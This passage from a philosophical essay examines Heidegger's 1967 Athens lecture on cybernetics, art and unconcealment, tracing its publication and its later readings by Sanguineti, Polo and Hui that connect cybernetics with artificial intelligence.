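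The argument allows that planning can be useful. A weekly day of rest depends on rules and a calendar, but people who keep it set aside time in which they produce nothing. Heidegger could accept this as preparation. He says people would be presumptuous to imagine that they could break open the enclosure, but that it will not open unless they take part. Their first contribution is to face the questions he has raised and think about what prevails in the enclosure. He even supposes that breaking it open may not be the point.

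### The step back to unconcealment

Heidegger wants thinking to take a "step back". It should gain some distance from world civilization, without denying it, and turn to something the Greeks named but had to leave unthought. He does not mean reviving ancient Greece or taking refuge with its earliest philosophers.

Heidegger uses the famous Greek light to explain an openness that the Greeks called *aletheia*, or unconcealment. He argues that light can fall on an olive tree only if the tree has already emerged into something open. The light brightens this openness but does not produce it. Darkness needs it too, because otherwise nobody could walk through the dark. Space could not give things their places, nor time their hours and years, if openness did not already prevail in both.

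Unconcealment always depends on concealment. Heidegger finds this relation in another fragment of Heraclitus (number 123), usually translated as "nature loves to hide". He renders it as saying that hiding belongs to physis, meaning whatever emerges of itself. The openness itself also stays hidden, because people notice the things that appear and not the openness that lets them appear.

The argument about light and darkness gives a fair reason to think that appearing depends on a condition that is not itself a visible thing. It does not show that this condition has a history, that it has been withheld for centuries or that art comes from it. Heidegger raises these larger ideas as questions, asking whether people's closure to destiny might be a long withholding of unconcealment and whether art might have originated in the same hidden domain. He says that "we do not know" whether people will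 again find a dwelling on earth shaped by that domain.

### What a work of art can still do

Heidegger asks whether a work of art must point to what human beings do not have at their disposal, since otherwise it would only repeat what they already know and do. He suggests the work may have to keep silent about what hides itself, and so awaken awe before what nobody can plan, steer, calculate or make. Such art would not be feedback, because it would give people nothing to adjust.

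This is a more modest role than the one he gave art thirty years before. In *The Origin of the Work of Art* (1935–36), Heidegger says that the artist and the work are each the origin of the other, and that art is the origin of both. Art in that essay is truth setting itself to work, and Vaughan stresses that a people first comes to have a history through great art. In his 1934–35 lectures on the poet Hölderlin, Heidegger had placed the poet beside the thinker and the founder of a state. In the Athens lecture he leaves out the state-founder, and the work no longer founds a people's history. But he still assumes that great art once drew its limits from the world of a people.

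He had also become dissatisfied with his earlier terms. In notes he made in a 1960 edition of the essay, reproduced in *Holzwege* (Heidegger, 1977), he called the essay inadequate because it used the word "truth" for the clearing, his name for the openness in which things appear. In another note, he called the talk of an "origin" (*Ursprung*) misleading. The title of the Athens lecture uses *Herkunft* instead, which is closer to "provenance" and suggests where art comes from more than a point at which it began.

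"The Origin of the Work of Art" already describes art as stock. Heidegger writes there that dealers ship works like coal from the Ruhr, and that Beethoven's quartets lie in the publisher's storeroom like potatoes in a cellar. In 1935 he presented this deliberately crude view before moving to a better one. By 1967 he was asking whether industrial society leaves room for any other view of art.

Vaughan thinks art now reveals the age by failing. A poem by Hölderlin or van Gogh's painting of peasant shoes invites people into a way of experiencing things that they cannot sustain in a technical world. That failure makes them feel how marginal art has become and how completely technology dominates. This reading explains why Heidegger returned to art even though he expected so little of modern artists. It is less evident in the lecture's closing questions, which concern what a successful work would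 point to. Vaughan also needs a way to tell a revealing failure from an ordinary one, since a reader may fail to respond to Hölderlin because the translation is poor.

Biemel asks whether Beethoven's last string quartets open a world that cybernetic subjectivity does not determine. If they do, art made two centuries after Galileo could still escape the victory of method, and the same scores that lie in the cellar like potatoes would be works in Heidegger's full sense. But Biemel doubts that many people can hear the quartets this way, and says they may be as remote from us as the earliest Greek art.

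### Does unconcealment depend on human beings?

Near the end of the lecture, Heidegger says people do know that the unconcealment hidden in the Greek light is "older and more primordial and consequently more enduring than every work and fabrication" of human beings (translated by Capobianco, 2017, in *Overcoming the Subjectivisms of Our Age*). Capobianco treats unconcealment as another name for Being, the process through which all things come to be. He concludes that Being is independent of humanity and unfolds both before and after it, though he grants that the two are related for as long as there are human beings.

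The sentence does not support this conclusion. Heidegger compares unconcealment with human *works*, and Capobianco restates this as a comparison with human beings. He makes the same substitution earlier, when he says that what comes before all art must therefore come before the human being. But people could have existed before art, and something that outlasts human works may still depend on human beings. English, for example, is older than every poem in it and may outlast them all, yet it could not exist without speakers.

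In the *Spiegel* interview Heidegger also said that Being needs human beings for its revelation, preservation and formation, and even that it cannot be Being without this need. In Athens he similarly denies that the enclosure can open without them. Capobianco has better evidence in two other texts he quotes, from 1941 and 1944–45. In one Heidegger says that Being never depends on existing humanity, and in the other that truth remains independent of the human being. A defender could reconcile these statements with the interview by saying that Being needs people in order to be revealed but not in order to be, though the interview's wording makes that difficult. The lecture itself supports the smaller claim that human beings do not make the openness in which things appear, and so cannot be the measure of everything. That is still enough for Heidegger's criticism of industrial society.

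### Is this a counsel of passivity?

If planning, willpower and perhaps even hope belong to the enclosure, Heidegger may seem to leave people nothing to do but wait. He reinforced this impression in his *Spiegel* interview, where he said that philosophy could not bring about any immediate change in the world, that only a god could still save us, and that thinking and poetry could at most prepare people for the god's appearance or absence. Vaughan disagrees and describes Heidegger's attitude as a difficult discipline that keeps things from becoming fixed as scientific objects.

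Heidegger answers the charge in the Athens lecture. He says that thinking about the enclosure is itself the decisive act through which people's relation to the world can begin to change, rather than a mere prelude to action. He adds that the old division between theory and practice fails to capture it. Biemel admits that this sounds pretentious but thinks it sounds that way only to people who measure everything by technical efficiency. Heidegger's account of method supports the claim better. The victory of method also began with a decision, which in his view remade the world. If thinking had such consequences in the seventeenth century, it could have them again.

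Heidegger ends with lines from an ode by Pindar, in which a word that comes from deep in the heart, with the favour of the Graces, outlives the deed. But Pindar wrote the ode for a young wrestler's victory, so the word depended on a deed. Heidegger shows that thinking can be a form of action, but not how it should guide other actions. A planner could accept everything he says about the enclosure and still not know whether to dam a valley.

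## Publication and readers from 1967 to 2026

Heidegger discussed the lecture in letters with the political theorist Hannah Arendt, a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany who had been his student and lover in the 1920s. Polt reports that Heidegger agreed with her comment on futurology. Arendt said that when people calculate the future, they abolish the genuine future, which comes toward humanity and not from it. The German word for future, *Zukunft*, fits her point because it literally suggests something coming toward someone. In Athens Heidegger had used the Latin word *futurum* for the future that futurologists calculate.

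Arendt's claim goes further than Heidegger's in the lecture, where he says only that the calculated future is the present prolonged. Taken literally, her claim is false, because events that nobody calculated still happen. Suppose the town that planned for 3 per cent growth loses its main employer. The council may treat the closure as an error in the forecast, enter a new growth rate and calculate again. Arendt's point then holds in the sense that the council can understand a surprise only as a fault in its numbers. But a closure can also make people ask what they want their town to be.

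Klostermann published the surviving letters in German in 1998, and an English translation followed in 2004. Heidegger's private *Black Notebooks*, which Arendt never saw, began to appear in 2014. In their introduction to García's *On Reconciliation* (2018), Anna-Sophie Springer and Etienne Turpin summarize the philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy's finding that Heidegger's notebooks treated Jews as the most identifiable agents of the world's devastation and associated them with calculation. The Athens lecture contains nothing of the kind and traces the rule of the calculable to European physics. But the lecture mainly criticizes calculation, so readers now have reason to ask what else contributed to Heidegger's hostility to it. The answer would not refute the lecture's argument about method, and Arendt's version of the point about the future does not depend on it.

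### Cybernetics in Heidegger's later texts

Heidegger returned to the lecture's theme of art in "Art and Space" (1969), a short text on sculpture that does not discuss cybernetics. He asks whether the uniform space of Galileo and Newton is the only true space, and suggests that a sculpture opens up a place instead of occupying a space that was already there.

Heidegger returned to cybernetics in seminars at Le Thor in Provence and, in 1973, at Zähringen, a district of Freiburg. Sanguineti notes that the records are third-person transcripts that Heidegger approved, so their exact wording is weaker evidence than the lecture's. He kept his account of genetics and said that biology can prepare to master how human beings come into existence only once it becomes biophysics. He extended the account to anthropology, which he thought was becoming an "anthropophysics" based on statistics. In Athens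 he had asked whether art was turning into feedback, but at Le Thor in 1969 he went further and said that cybernetics replaces philosophy and poetry.

Heidegger seems to have dropped the claim that industrial society is a subject facing a world of objects. Sanguineti quotes him as saying that strictly there are no longer any objects, only consumer goods, which newer goods soon replace. Sanguineti assigns this passage to Le Thor, though his page references point to the Zähringen seminar. Either way, Heidegger had returned to his 1965 view that objects dissolve into stock. He still criticized a humanity that relies only on itself, but now directed this criticism at Marx, whom he read as the thinker of human beings who produce themselves.

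### How the lecture reached print

At Le Thor, Heidegger told the participants that a few people should keep this kind of thinking alive, away from all publicity, so that a tradition might become possible in the distant future. The Athens lecture also reached its readers with little publicity. On 10 March 1974 he gave the manuscript to Walter Biemel, with a dedication thanking him for helping to prepare the collected works. The dedication is printed in the Slovenian edition of the lecture.

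The German text came out in 1983, seven years after Heidegger's death. It appeared in both *Distanz und Nähe*, a volume for Biemel's 65th birthday, and *Denkerfahrungen*, a collection that Heidegger's son Hermann edited. The *Cahiers de l'Herne* published a French translation the same year. A Greek translation followed in 2006, and an English one by Dimitrios Latsis, with corrections by Ullrich Haase, in 2013. According to a note to the English text, volume 80 of the collected works will eventually include the lecture. In 2020 Klostermann published the part of that volume that covers 1935 to 1967.

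The *Spiegel* interview appeared in a mass-circulation magazine less than ten years after it took place, five days after Heidegger's death. An English translation of his 1964 essay on the end of philosophy had been available since 1972. For about forty years, English readers looking for Heidegger's view of cybernetics had mainly a one-word answer in the interview and a few paragraphs in the essay. They could easily conclude that his main concern was the fate of philosophy as an academic subject, and that it had little to do with genes, forecasts or art.

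German and French readers had the lecture from 1983, so late publication only partly explains its neglect. Sanguineti remarks that scholars who write about Heidegger and technology seldom mention cybernetics, and he names seven exceptions. Capurro's work dates from 1981, before the lecture was in print, and the other six date from 2011 to 2024. The English translation and the rise of machine learning both fall within those later years, and the rise of machine learning probably did more to revive interest. Biemel and Vaughan used the lecture but were mainly interested in what it says about art.

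Recent writers on Heidegger and artificial intelligence still start from different texts. Sanguineti uses the Athens lecture directly, but gives it only about a page and relies more on the 1965 talk. *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025) starts from Heidegger's general view of technology as a historical way of disclosing things. It considers genome engineering and synthetic biology alongside ChatGPT, much as the lecture put genetics beside automatic machines. The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui relies on the *Spiegel* answer and the 1964 essay. In his introduction to the essay collection *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024), Hui says that Heidegger saw cybernetics as a triumph of method. The phrase resembles the Athens lecture, but by method Hui means a scientific approach that became dominant, as mechanism had in Descartes's time, rather than a decision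 made before research begins.

### Is Heidegger's cybernetics artificial intelligence?

Sanguineti argues that what Heidegger called cybernetics is equivalent to what is now called artificial intelligence. He begins with Wiener, from whom Heidegger took his understanding of cybernetics. Wiener did not use the term "artificial intelligence", but he imagined a car factory run by a high-speed computing machine that would draw logical consequences from its instructions and revise them when something unforeseen happened. Wiener also warned that a machine that learns might not make the decisions its makers would have made. He compared this danger to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a charm brings disaster on a family by granting their wishes literally.

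Sanguineti then discusses Heidegger's 1962 lecture on language, which describes how a computer gets from sequences of signs to a decision. He takes this to be the idea of an algorithm under another name. He concludes that one could replace "cybernetics" with "artificial intelligence" throughout the 1965 talk without changing its sense. He concedes that the two are not strictly the same, since cybernetics concerns control that adjusts and improves itself, while artificial intelligence concerns processing data to get a result that suits a system's goals.

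This difference matters more at some stages of an AI system's life than at others. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by one adjustable number, called a weight, and should return 6 when given 2. The weight starts at 1, so the model returns 2 and is off by 4. A training rule that adds a quarter of the error to the weight raises it to 2, and the model returns 4. The next two rounds give 5 and 5.5. The error halves each time, as it did in the heated room. Engineers train models with billions of weights using a more complex version of this procedure. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and a model does not correct itself if it translates a sentence and then stops. But a program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is a control loop.

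Sanguineti's substitution therefore works well for training and for programs that act on the results of their own actions, but badly for the 1962 lecture, in which Heidegger said that a computer needs every sign to have exactly one meaning. That is still true of a computer's electrical pulses, but a language model takes in ordinary sentences and uses the surrounding words to tell a river bank from a savings bank. Heidegger feared that machines would push people toward unambiguous speech, but for now people can speak to machines more or less as they speak to each other. This objection does not apply to the Athens lecture, which requires only that one process steer another through information.

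### Polo's more favourable view

Sanguineti accepts Heidegger's warning about control but thinks his view of cybernetics is one-sided. He says Wiener described both living things that keep reorganizing themselves against disorder and the machines that imitate them, while Heidegger considered only the machines. Sanguineti attributes this partly to Heidegger's lack of a philosophy of nature and partly to his idea of power, taken from Nietzsche, as pure will imposing itself on everything else.

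For an alternative he turns to Aristotle, Thomas Aquinas and the Spanish philosopher Leonardo Polo (1926–2013), who lectured in 1981 on cybernetics as the logic of life. Polo uses Aristotle's distinction between actions that end in something outside the agent, as building ends in a house, and actions that remain in the agent and develop it, such as seeing or understanding. He argues that the second kind also involves feedback. A student who has worked through a proof finds the next one easier because doing the first has changed her. In Polo's terms, the act is an output that returns as an input in the form of a habit. This feedback can strengthen the mind through good habits or damage it through bad ones.

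Sanguineti adds Aquinas's account of how people act, in which they learn something, weigh the alternatives and command an action. He matches these steps with information, preference and control. He also argues that ruling need not mean forcing. People can possess and control things, but they can only guide other free persons, through law or, better, friendship. He considers artificial intelligence an instrument, and a good one if people use it for their own growth and for love, service and contemplation.

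An animal dies if its self-regulation fails, and Polo's distinction adds a second difference between living things and machines, which is that a living thing can also grow by correcting itself. Sanguineti goes too far in saying that Heidegger has no philosophy of nature, since *physis* is central to the Athens lecture. But he is right that Heidegger does not explain how an organism keeps itself alive. In the lecture, Heidegger describes mountains and olive trees as emerging into their limits in the same way.

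Polo was objecting to Heidegger's *Spiegel* answer. He thought cybernetics was one of the areas where science approaches philosophy, but that it could not replace philosophy. Heidegger could reply that Polo illustrates his point: if a philosopher in Aristotle's tradition describes virtue in terms of inputs and outputs, the idea of the control loop has spread further than the lecture says. Polo could answer that he uses the loop without its mechanical meaning and starts from life and habit, but then it is hard to see what the engineering terms add to Aristotle.

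Sanguineti's conclusion about instruments is harder to defend. It relies on the view of technology as a means to an end, which Heidegger had called correct but incomplete in 1953. It also requires that good purposes can keep technology from changing what things are for people, which Sanguineti mostly assumes. Polo's theory even counts against his conclusion, because if every act changes the person who performs it, someone who lets a machine write all his letters will also change, however good his reasons.

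### Hui's loops and Heidegger's

Hui accepts that cybernetics completed Western philosophy and asks what can come after it. In *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, he told Lovink (2019) that Heidegger was right about the end of metaphysics but that one must now think beyond him. Early modern thinkers modelled the world on machines such as clocks, in which each part pushes the next and one broken gear stops everything. In 1790 Kant set the organism against this model, and philosophers after him thought in organic terms. Cybernetic machines work in loops, as organisms do, so they undid the contrast between machine and organism that this philosophy depended on.

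Hui calls this kind of looping "recursivity". A process returns to itself to determine what it does next, and each round differs from the last. An accident can wreck a clock, but Hui says that a recursive system needs accidents to develop. He also says that machine learning uses them as a living thing does.

*ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (Hui, 2023), an essay on the excitement and fear that followed ChatGPT's release, applies this idea to critics of artificial intelligence. Hui singles out John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Searle concludes that a computer following rules need not understand anything either. Hui objects that Searle has an eighteenth-century machine in mind. Hui thinks that people who expect machines to replace them, or to bring about the end of the world,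 rely on similar stereotypes. He would rather treat machines as prostheses that extend what their users can do.

The objection to Searle fails because the rules in the room can include an instruction to go back to an earlier step with the latest result, so the man can carry out any loop that a computer can. Hui himself mentions that recursive functions are equivalent to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This equivalence implies that any general-purpose computer can use recursion, including the one Searle's man imitates.

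The complaint about outdated machines does not apply to Heidegger either, whom the essay does not name, because the Athens lecture concerns feedback and self-regulation, not clockwork. Hui's remarks about accidents are more relevant. Engineers who build learning systems need not eliminate the human "disturbing factor", because they can use disturbances. For instance, when a user corrects a bad translation, engineers can include the correction in the next round of training. This would make the enclosure Heidegger described harder to leave, because even objections to the system could help improve it. Hui sees a danger of this kind and wants philosophers to resist systems that take in everything.

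### Did cybernetics disappear?

In the 2024 collection, Hui says that cybernetics and today's artificial intelligence belong to different ages, but he thinks cybernetics supplied the theory of knowledge behind modern automation. This position is more careful than Sanguineti's equation of the two, but it has to account for the decline of cybernetics itself. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles notes that the word "cybernetics" seemed to have left public discussion by the 1970s. The subject has also slowly disappeared from university courses, although the Australian National University recently founded a School of Cybernetics. Philosophy departments still exist, so the *Spiegel* answer was wrong as a prediction about universities.

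Hui replies that cybernetics may have become omnipresent, like air, which people do not notice as long as they can breathe. The comparison alone does not prove this, since a field that had died out would be just as hard to notice. As evidence, Hui describes the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which launched artificial intelligence as a field, as a response to the aftermath of the Macy conferences. He also points to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who found in cybernetics the best description of how markets work. But the Dartmouth example also weakens his case, because John McCarthy, who helped organize the conference, later wrote that he had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics.

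A better test is whether people in a field set a target, measure how far they are from it and correct their course. A hospital that adjusts its staffing every hour to the number of patients arriving passes, but storing records on computers is not enough. Control engineers, central bankers and people who train AI models would pass, while a historian who reads scanned letters would not. By this test, cybernetic practice is very common but still some way from universal. The disappearance of cybernetics as a discipline is less of a problem for the Athens lecture than for the *Spiegel* answer, because a decision about what counts as an object of research can outlast the science that first made it explicit.

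Hui wants to go beyond Heidegger's verdict by keeping cybernetics while recognizing its limits and looking for other ways to use it. In his 1964 essay, Heidegger had said that the end of philosophy begins a world civilization based on Western European thought. Hui takes this as a reason to draw on other traditions, and uses "cosmotechnics" for the idea that cultures and periods understand technology differently. Babich (2023), in *Heidegger's Questioning After Technology*, complains that authors like Hui borrow the title of Heidegger's essay on technology and then change the subject. Hui does change the subject, but he says openly that he wants to move past Heidegger.

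The historical cases in Hui's collection are a bigger difficulty because they show scientists in Chile, Poland, the Soviet Union and China adapting cybernetics to local problems, which is not yet the same as thinking about technology differently. Hui himself describes China's one-child policy as an implicit application of cybernetics. The problem may have been local, but Heidegger would have recognized the planners' method of steering human reproduction toward a numerical target.
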